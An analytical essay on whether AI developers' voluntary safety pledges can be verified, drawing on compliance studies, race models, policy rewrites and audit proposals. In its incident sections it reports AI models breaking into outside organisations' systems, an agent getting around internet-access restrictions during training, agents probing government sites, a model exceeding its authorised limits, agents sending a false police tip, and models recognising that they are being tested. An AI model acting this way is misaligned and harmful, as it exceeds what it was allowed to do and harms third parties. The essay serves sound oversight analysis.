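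In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, policies that tie safeguards to their models' levels of capability, and four more have joined since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had not yet published one. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a model's release, eight included conditions for halting its development, and all twelve included some provision for later updates.

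The most recent pledges are in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It has one page of text and one of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to set up internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The signatories add that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

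The Joint Commitment has no enforcement clause. Trump called it "morally binding", but Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that no law or regulation backs it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the approach's flexibility but asks who will decide whether a company's controls are "robust" and what will happen if they are not. It suggests that because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks them. This would constrain the companies somewhat, but only where the agency could discover and prove a breach.

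The companies have since agreed to some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said after a meeting on 3 December 2026 that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day. These dates make some failures much easier to recognise. A company with no auditor in January will have missed its target, whereas in October it could have said that it was still looking.

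### What outsiders can see

The table sorts the main contents of these pledges by how much of the performance outsiders can observe.

| Undertaking | Where companies made it | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Published documents** | | |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | The framework and any later changes to it |
| Report a model's capabilities and limits | White House, 2023 | The report, but not what the company left out |
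| Reward people who report flaws | White House, 2023 | The scheme and its terms |
| **Partly visible testing and safeguards** | | |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | White House, 2023; most frameworks | The results the company chooses to publish |
| Protect released models against misuse | All twelve frameworks | How the model responds when outsiders try to misuse it |
| Hire an external auditor | Joint Commitment | Whether there is an auditor, but not necessarily what the auditor finds |
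| **Hidden matters** | | |
| Keep model weights secure | White House, 2023; eleven frameworks | A general description, or a theft that becomes public |
| Control how models behave during training and inside the company | Joint Commitment | Very little, unless an incident affects someone else |
| Stop developing a dangerous model | Eight frameworks | The company's announcement, if it makes one |

The pledges that would matter most in an emergency are mostly among the hardest for outsiders to verify. Anthropic added another on 30 November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that, besides delaying some training and releases, the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Employees could tell whether the company had kept to this because the waiting period has an exact length, but outsiders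 could not, because they do not know when a model finishes training or what staff then do with it.

A pledge can therefore be precisely worded even when outsiders cannot see whether a company keeps it. The 2023 pledge to protect children has the opposite problem. Much of what a company does about it is public, but Wang and colleagues found the wording so broad that they could hardly say what would count as keeping it.

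### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 commitments is the most thorough attempt to measure how well companies have kept their pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for material that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 per cent. The whole team discussed the rest.

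The average score was 52 per cent, according to the summary Wang and colleagues published with the conference proceedings. (Other versions of the paper give 53 or 54 per cent, and the scores listed for individual companies average 52.5 per cent.) OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

| Companies | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | 74.4 per cent |
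| Ten other companies | 40.7 per cent |
| Signed in July 2023 | 69.0 per cent |
| Signed in September 2023 | 44.6 per cent |

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none got full marks. (The body of the paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but this cannot be right. There were three indicators, so the other five companies could have scored at most two-thirds each, for an overall average of about 21 per cent.)

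These figures measure publicly documented compliance rather than reliability, r. A company scored a point only if the researchers found public evidence from the company that it had done what the indicator described, so a zero might mean that it had done nothing or that it had acted without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their performance. A company may also have a good reason to keep quiet, as the builders of a secret deterrent do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing details of how a company guards its weights could help a thief.

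If companies publish evidence only of security measures they have really taken, their score equals the share of promised measures they have taken multiplied by the share of those they disclose. A score of 17 per cent would then mean that they had taken 34 per cent of the promised measures if they disclosed half of what they did, or 85 per cent if they disclosed a fifth. The score is consistent with both cases, so the study is weak evidence that companies have neglected the security of their model weights, but strong evidence that the public had little basis at the end of 2024 for believing that companies were protecting them.

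Scores can also be too high. Companies that made no audio or visual models still got points for marking the output of such models, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent, compared with 84 per cent among the eight companies that did make them. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company was doing something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

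A high score also does not show that the pledge changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a developer wants customers to know what its product can do. In Schelling's terms, that part of the pledge was closer to an assurance than to a promise. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority. Doing so can slow a release, so this part of the pledge is a better test of whether a company will do something it would otherwise avoid. But it happens inside the company, so the low score may again partly reflect companies not disclosing what they did.

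The gap between early and late signatories could have arisen even if both groups were equally faithful to their word. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first seven companies' existing business practices. Several of the later signatories do not build large models of their own, so parts of the pledge hardly applied to them. Large developers may also publish more.

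### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI developers on their safety practices, including some they never promised to adopt. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 edition of the institute's index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using mostly public material and a survey the institute sent to the companies. Five companies completed the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

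Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of these three answered the survey, so some of the difference in grades may come from what the reviewers could see, as with Wang and colleagues' zeros.

The institute is not neutral, having long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI. When its chair, Max Tegmark, announced the results, he said companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios notes that several of the reviewers share these concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights for anyone to use and adapt. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that openness allows independent scrutiny.

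These objections affect the grades much more than the report's main finding about pledges. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Whether a C is fair depends on what one thinks a developer should do, but anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy, though people may still disagree about whether a particular change weakens it.

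### Breaking, rewriting and reading narrowly

A company breaks a pledge if it fails to do what the pledge requires while the pledge is in force. It rewrites a pledge if it changes the commitment before the time comes to act on it. It reads a pledge narrowly if it keeps the wording but argues that the pledge doesn't cover the case at hand. Critics may call all three broken promises, but each leaves different evidence.

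Rewriting pledges makes r harder to estimate. Suppose a company promises to stop work if it ever builds a dangerous model, and it builds one three years later. If the pledge has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, and the company has a 95 per cent chance of honouring it if it survives, the chance that the company will stop as first promised is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.49. A researcher who counted only breaches of pledges in force would put the company's reliability at 0.95, which would mislead anyone who had made plans based on the original promise.

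When a company publicly revises a safety pledge, people who learn of the change in time can at least stop relying on the pledge, whereas they will still consider the company as reliable as before if it breaks the pledge in secret.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to add specified safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, or else pause. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls it the strongest safety commitment any leading developer had made. She writes about the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

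In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the core commitment to pause if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic staff gave two reasons for changing the policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

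Karnofsky's point about pledges of this form is serious. Anthropic ran the tests that decided whether it had to pause. A company in this position has much to lose by finding a dangerous capability, so it has a reason to test less thoroughly or to interpret ambiguous results in its own favor. Outsiders would struggle to detect either. A company may therefore test more honestly under a weaker pledge, but it then has less obligation to act on the results.

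Anthropic openly announced that it was revising its policy, and Gallagher doesn't accuse it of breaking the old one. But anyone who assumed in 2023 that Anthropic would pause whatever its competitors did was wrong about what it would do in 2026. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the lost returns. They reasoned from the companies' incentives, much as player 1 in Slantchev's crisis game works out that player 2's promise is empty.

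Their prediction about the pledge was right, but this does not mean that Anthropic will never stop for safety reasons. In his November 2026 essay, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he thought a general halt to AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he added that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

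Amodei's statement is also a conditional promise, but the condition has changed. The original policy required the company to pause if a model reached a stated level of capability without the matching safeguards, and the company could publish its test results for others to examine. Under Amodei's statement, the company stops if its leaders change their minds about whether safe AI is possible, and nobody outside could show that they had changed their minds and carried on anyway.

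### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Under the second version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, a model that reaches "High" capability in a tracked field must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before release. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it classified as High in cybersecurity.

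The disagreement is about which safeguards this classification required. According to the Midas Project, the classification required safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

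OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model could also act on its own over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

If its critics are right, OpenAI broke its pledge, but by its own account it kept its word because it had never promised what they expected. Gallagher classifies the case as "evading the rules" and points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release. OpenAI had published the facts itself, but no third party had the authority to decide whether they amounted to a breach.

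OpenAI said that it had no robust way to evaluate whether a model could act on its own over long periods. By its own interpretation, it had therefore promised certain safeguards under a condition that it could not reliably test for. A cautious developer could treat the condition as met whenever there was doubt. If the developer instead waits for proof it cannot obtain, the promise may never take effect.

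Schelling predicted that this sort of argument would arise over threats with vague boundaries. A company that makes a safety pledge drafts the wording, decides what it means, and gains from a narrow interpretation. Publishing that interpretation before the company has a model waiting for release would be better evidence of good faith. An interpretation that first appears alongside the release may be sincere, but a company looking for an excuse would offer the same one.

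### Harder cases to classify

xAI's framework of August 2025 included an unusually clear limit. According to Gallagher, the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said that the threshold did not apply because this was a coding model.

Gallagher classifies this as ignoring the rules. The case for calling it a breach is stronger than in the OpenAI dispute, because xAI set a numerical limit and the model was well over it. But the pledge was less firm than its precise number suggested. METR quotes xAI's framework as outlining thresholds that the company "may utilize", so xAI could argue that it never committed to applying the threshold to every model.

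Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Outsiders could not see whether Google had run new evaluations for the update.

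When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google added that it had done additional evaluations and that they had confirmed the launch was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with separate safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

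If Google carried out adequate evaluations before the release, it may have kept its pledge to evaluate, even though users had nothing to read for a week. Otherwise it broke the pledge, and the public could not tell which had happened. Google's first answer probably lowered its perceived reliability more than silence would have, because the later release made that answer look wrong.

### Incidents that came to light late

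Companies have also had to explain what their models did during testing and training. KTVU lists several cases from 2026 in which models broke into other organisations' computer systems. These cases were discovered in different ways.

| Developer | What happened | How it became known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Its models broke into Hugging Face, an AI company | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI announced about a week later, on 21 July, that its models were responsible |
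| Anthropic | Claude broke into three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
| Google | Gemini broke into three companies in May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal* |

An incident involving OpenAI and access to an online portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, was also slow to emerge. The access took place in June 2026, but OpenAI did not discover it until August and reported it to the government on 10 September.

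A company cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed, however honest it is, so the delay in noticing is better evidence about its monitoring than about its good faith. The company did control the delay in reporting. But the 2023 commitment to share information about dangers with governments was loosely worded. A company that investigated for several weeks before reporting could argue that it had kept its word, while someone who expected a report within days would call the same conduct a breach.

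For conduct inside a company, the detection probability, q, depends on whether the developer notices an incident and then reports it. If a developer notices 60 per cent of such incidents and reports half of those, and nobody else finds any, q is 0.3. Even if it reported everything it noticed, q could not rise above 0.6. Better monitoring would help, but it would also give the company more bad news to publish. Anthropic found its three cases by going through 141,000 test runs. A developer that had never looked would have had nothing to disclose, and might have seemed safer to a careless observer.

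It is hard to say whether these intrusions broke any pledge at the time, but the Joint Commitment now addresses them directly. Its signatories promise "robust internal controls" to monitor their models and ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. If a signatory's model breaks into another company, critics can say that the controls did not ensure what was promised, and the signatory can reply that it promised to have robust controls and had them.

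## Arguments for and against believing unverifiable safety pledges

People who cannot check whether a developer has kept a pledge must still decide how much to believe it. The argument for giving it almost no weight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders cannot see whether the developer keeps the pledge.
2. Breaking it pays most when keeping it matters most, because rivals are then close.
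3. The penalty a developer can expect for breaking it is smaller than the gain.
4. An unreliable developer would therefore make the same pledge as a reliable one, so the pledge should barely change a careful observer's estimate of what the developer will do.

Current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, they wrote that their employers knew a great deal about risks that the public did not, and had "strong financial incentives" to avoid oversight. An October 2026 Associated Press report, carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, quotes two critics of the Joint Commitment. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said that self-regulation had consistently failed.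 David Robinson, who had just resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the agreement "no substitute for hard law".

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the pledge adds little. Someone who already thought a developer 70 per cent likely to act safely should still think so after hearing it. A refusal to pledge may be more informative. Suppose 95 per cent of reliable developers and 90 per cent of unreliable ones would sign, and an observer thinks the two types equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a signature raises the probability that the developer is reliable from 0.5 to 0.51, while a refusal lowers it to 0.33.

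### Whether outsiders would find out

Outsiders learn some of what happens inside these companies from leaks, departing staff and incidents that affect other people. Their chance of hearing about a breach depends partly on how many employees know about it. Suppose each employee who knows has a 1 per cent chance of making it public, independently of the others. The breach then comes out about 5 per cent of the time if 5 people know, 39 per cent if 50 know, and more than 99 per cent if 500 know.

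A developer that had promised to stop a large training run could hardly continue it without many of its staff noticing. But three or four people might be enough to decide that an ambiguous test result does not count. This reasoning suggests that pledges about testing and judgement are much easier to break secretly than pledges to stop.

Employees do not act independently, though, because the same things deter all of them. The 2024 letter complained of broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal activity, and breaking a voluntary pledge may not be illegal. OpenAI replied that its staff could use an anonymous hotline and raise concerns with a safety committee that included board members. These channels would help the company correct a breach, but the public would not learn about it through them.

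In October 2026, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, their colleagues may now be more cautious about speaking to outsiders.

Incidents are easiest to discover when they have a victim. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's models because it happened on Hugging Face's own systems. A skipped test or poorly guarded model weights have no victim until something goes wrong.

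### Whether breaking a pledge pays when rivals are close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

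A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e is 1, a team minds losing to a rival as much as it minds a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team must set its own safety just below s − Δ to overtake. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore prefers to overtake whenever s is above Δ/e, and the leader prevents this by lowering its own safety to Δ/e. If Δ is at least e, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

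| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Risk of disaster, e = 1 | Risk of disaster, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A leader that is far ahead would be safe without promising anything, so its pledge would only reassure others. The pledge matters when the race is close. Suppose there are two teams, with e at 1 and Δ at 0.1. If the leader could bind itself to full safety and its rival knew this, the rival would win with safety just under 0.9, and the risk of disaster would fall from 90 per cent to about 10. But the leader's payoff would be zero, compared with 0.1 if it cut its own safety. In this model, the sceptics are right that the most useful pledges are the most tempting to break.

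The model leaves out most of what might discourage a breach. In it, teams race only once, and nobody punishes a team for cutting corners. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI development may instead be a race without a finish, and that companies entering a market late sometimes do better than the first. If being first is worth little, a team gains little by breaking a pledge to get there.

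*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds both promises and punishment. In its model, developers copy whichever strategies have been most successful. Careless developers work faster, but they may lose everything they have won if there is a disaster. When they work 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, carelessness spreads even though all developers would do better if everyone were careful. Below 33 per cent, carelessness is the better outcome in the model, which is plausible only because the model does not count harm to anyone outside the race.

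Before they start, two developers can agree to be careful. Those who decline are free to take risks, but if a developer agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution may slow it down as punishment. With this option, careful developers who punish cheats come to dominate in part of the problem range. They do less well when punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, and some developers who promise and then cheat survive.

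The good results depend on these sanctions, and the model assumes that breaches are seen. In one of its main cases, punishment reduces a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, well below a careful developer's speed of 1. If partners noticed only one breach in five, a cheat's average speed would be 1.3. Cheating would remain faster unless they noticed at least half of all breaches. Han and colleagues' results therefore give little support to a pledge whose performance is hidden, though they show that voluntary pledges can work when others can see and punish a breach.

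Askell and colleagues dispute the assumption that a developer always gains by racing against a careful rival. Suppose two developers each get 10 if both are careful and 0 if both race, while if only one is careful, it gets −10 and the one that races gets 8. A developer that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p expects 10p − 10(1 − p) from being careful and 8p from racing, so it will be careful if p is above 10/12, or about 0.83.

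If fines cut the gain from racing against a careful rival from 8 to 4, the threshold falls to about 0.63. If that gain were 12, no amount of trust would be enough. A developer's reliability can therefore depend on how far it trusts its rivals, as with the two states in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. Askell and colleagues also argue that close competition makes the problem worse, because it makes exploiting a careful rival more profitable and leads each side to expect the other to do so.

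### Whether the penalty is too small

A developer is penalized only if others discover the breach, so the claim that penalties are too small depends heavily on the claim that outsiders cannot see what the developer does.

Customers could impose part of the penalty. In its reply to the 2024 letter, OpenAI said that safe systems were critical to its business, and that the 92 per cent of Fortune 500 companies using its tools would not do so otherwise. Askell and colleagues give two reasons this may not be enough: customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

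The effect of investors is harder to predict. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. The Associated Press reports that some critics saw the calls as an attempt to win over investors before the companies' stock market listings. If investors value caution, a developer has more to lose if it is caught breaking a safety pledge, but an insincere developer also has more reason to make one.

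Employees can punish a breach even if the public doesn't know about it. Askell and colleagues point out that technology workers have shown they care about the social effects of what they build. A company that quietly breaks its word may lose researchers who would be hard to replace, and their departure can also alert outsiders.

The government's likely response to a breach is very uncertain. After the Joint Commitment was signed, the FTC said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. The Cato Institute asks whether sanctions for a breach would be limited to fines or could include export controls that amount to a ban. A developer cannot be sure the penalty would be small, but it also has reason to doubt there would be one, since President Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

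Experience in other industries suggests that official backing matters. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's self-inspection system with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which people generally consider less successful. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful sanctions.

All these penalties have limits. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is a weak deterrent to a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed the company's assets. Patell and Guest, writing about states, add that sums that seem large today might seem trivial if powerful AI brought massive economic growth. The premise that penalties are too small is therefore most convincing for pledges about the most powerful future systems. It is much less convincing for an ordinary product launch, where the extra profit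 from skipping a test may be small compared with the loss of a large customer.

### Pauses and withheld models as evidence

Developers have also taken steps in 2026 that took time and money. How much an observer should learn from such a step depends on whether an insincere developer would have done the same.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official confirming that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about Astra's delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the delay as perhaps the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model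 because of cyber concerns. OpenAI always said it would release Astra eventually.

OpenAI described its wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It reported "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, adds that the large run had restarted on 28 August and that a release was coming soon.

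An insincere developer might well have paused too. The pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which was already public. Another such incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation and damage to OpenAI's systems, so even a company that cared only about profit had good reason to secure its training environments before resuming. Outsiders also had to take OpenAI's word for the length and cost of the pause.

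OpenAI's classification of Astra is better evidence. The company ran the tests itself, and an insincere developer could have reported a level just below the threshold to avoid the extra safeguards. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, because announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises its capability. The announcement should therefore raise an observer's estimate of the company's sincerity only moderately.

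In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and testing its most capable models with tools. Press reports disagreed about the cause, which affects how strongly the pause counts as evidence of OpenAI's sincerity. The Press Trust of India attributed it to a training run in which an agent got around restrictions on internet access. An insincere developer could have stopped that run and said nothing. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. If so, OpenAI was already facing official scrutiny, and even an insincere developer would have had a strong legal reason to stop.

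That month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This looks like a bigger sacrifice than a two-week pause, and an insincere developer might have released the model and hoped that its monitoring would catch any trouble. But businesses do not want a system that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could have been liable for whatever the model did. OpenAI had also just begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a new product to sell.

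Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations. It had already disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests, so, like OpenAI, it had a selfish reason to prevent further break-ins. Its earlier search through its own test records is more informative because it could have chosen not to do it.

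In October, Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notification was "not optional". If the government enforces this, future disclosures will be weaker evidence of a developer's character, because insincere developers will have to make them too.

Anthropic had made a different sacrifice in April, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's cyber capabilities. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that the company published a 244-page safety document and gave access only to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare. Wider sales would have tempted an insincere developer to release the model, but such a developer might also have withheld it to avoid liability for attacks, please large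 partners and gain a reputation for having the most powerful model. Two months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so the April decision is better evidence of its preferences at the time than of whether its pledges bind it.

In October 2023, CSET compared OpenAI's publication of a safety document alongside GPT-4 with Anthropic's decision to delay its first chatbot, Claude, and considered the delay the more successful signal. Anthropic had given up an early chance to attract users and investment, whereas publishing a document requires little sacrifice. But a company may also delay a product because it isn't ready, and CSET warned that companies may think differently from governments about what they give up to send a signal.

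### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

A developer can make a pledge easier to keep by promising to be careful only if its rivals are. Askell and colleagues cite an early example from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". To act on this promise, OpenAI would have to know how close the other project was and how much it cared about safety.

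Suppose a developer promises to hold back as long as its rival does, and keeps this promise 95 per cent of the time when it believes the rival is holding back. The rival holds back with probability 0.9, but the developer recognises this only 80 per cent of the time, and it never mistakes a racing rival for a careful one. The probability that the developer holds back is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Its rival may interpret the other cases as bad faith and stop holding back too.

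To verify a developer's pledge to pause training only while its rival does the same, the public has to observe both companies. If the developer resumes training and says that its rival did so first, outsiders who cannot see inside the rival cannot tell whether this is the real reason or an excuse. An insincere developer might prefer this kind of conditional pledge because it provides an excuse, but a sincere one might also prefer it because an unconditional pledge would let a careless rival win.

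Anthropic's current policy depends on a different fact about rivals, because the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. This is close to what the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues would do without any pledge, so it is easier to believe than the original promise but also less useful. The condition also requires Anthropic to know how capable its rivals are, and in their model this knowledge can be dangerous. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 2 and e at 1, the risk of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capability. It rises to 33 per cent when each team knows its own, and to 42 per cent when everyone knows everyone's. Evidence that a rival has nearly caught up could therefore make both sides less careful, even though evidence that it is keeping its safety promises could build trust.

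### The cost of disbelieving a reliable developer

Doubting every pledge isn't always safe when the doubter is a competitor. In the example based on Askell and colleagues, a developer is careful only if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above 0.83. If the true probability is 0.95 but the developer estimates it at 0.6, the developer races. Its careful rival gets −10 instead of 10 and will probably race next time. Both then get 0, and the developer will think it was right not to trust its rival.

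A developer that distrusts a reliable rival loses only 1.4 on average in the first round, because it gets 7.6 from racing instead of 9 from taking care. If the rival's true reliability is only 0.3, a developer that trusts it loses 6.4 on average, getting −4 instead of the 2.4 it would have got from racing. Developers who look only one step ahead therefore have good reason to err towards distrust, even though under mutual distrust they each eventually forgo 10 in every round and expose everyone else to the risks of the race.

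Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. They use the assumption as a worst case but do not find it plausible. A regulator can act on it fairly safely, since one who doubts a pledge will probably ask for evidence or write a rule. But a rival developer that doubts the pledge may cut its own testing.

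## Ways to make safety pledges checkable

Outside checks can discourage a developer from breaking a pledge by raising the penalty for a breach or the probability, q, of detecting it. Better detection also helps observers learn more about developers that break their word anyway. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be reliable or to break its pledge every year. After three years without a detected breach, the probability that the developer is reliable, by Bayes' rule, is 0.54 if q is 0.05 and 0.66 if q is 0.2.

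### Audits

An auditor examines records that outsiders cannot see and reports its conclusions. This raises q, but it raises the penalty only if customers, investors or a government act on the report. The public usually gets the conclusions without most of the evidence, so it has to trust the auditor, although it needs to trust the developer less.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is not enough: a model can do harm inside the company long before release, the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which itself evaluates AI models, notes that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development than these tests do.

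Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify in public reports. Agreeing on the claim beforehand would also make disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex less likely.

Under the Joint Commitment, each developer chooses its own auditor. The Cato Institute sees this as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. Others worry about the auditor's independence. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

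Some auditors refuse payment but still depend on developers for access. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for this work, although developers have given it access to their models and free use of them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators a place inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Negotiations over the terms were difficult. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking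 approval rights over the full text of reports.

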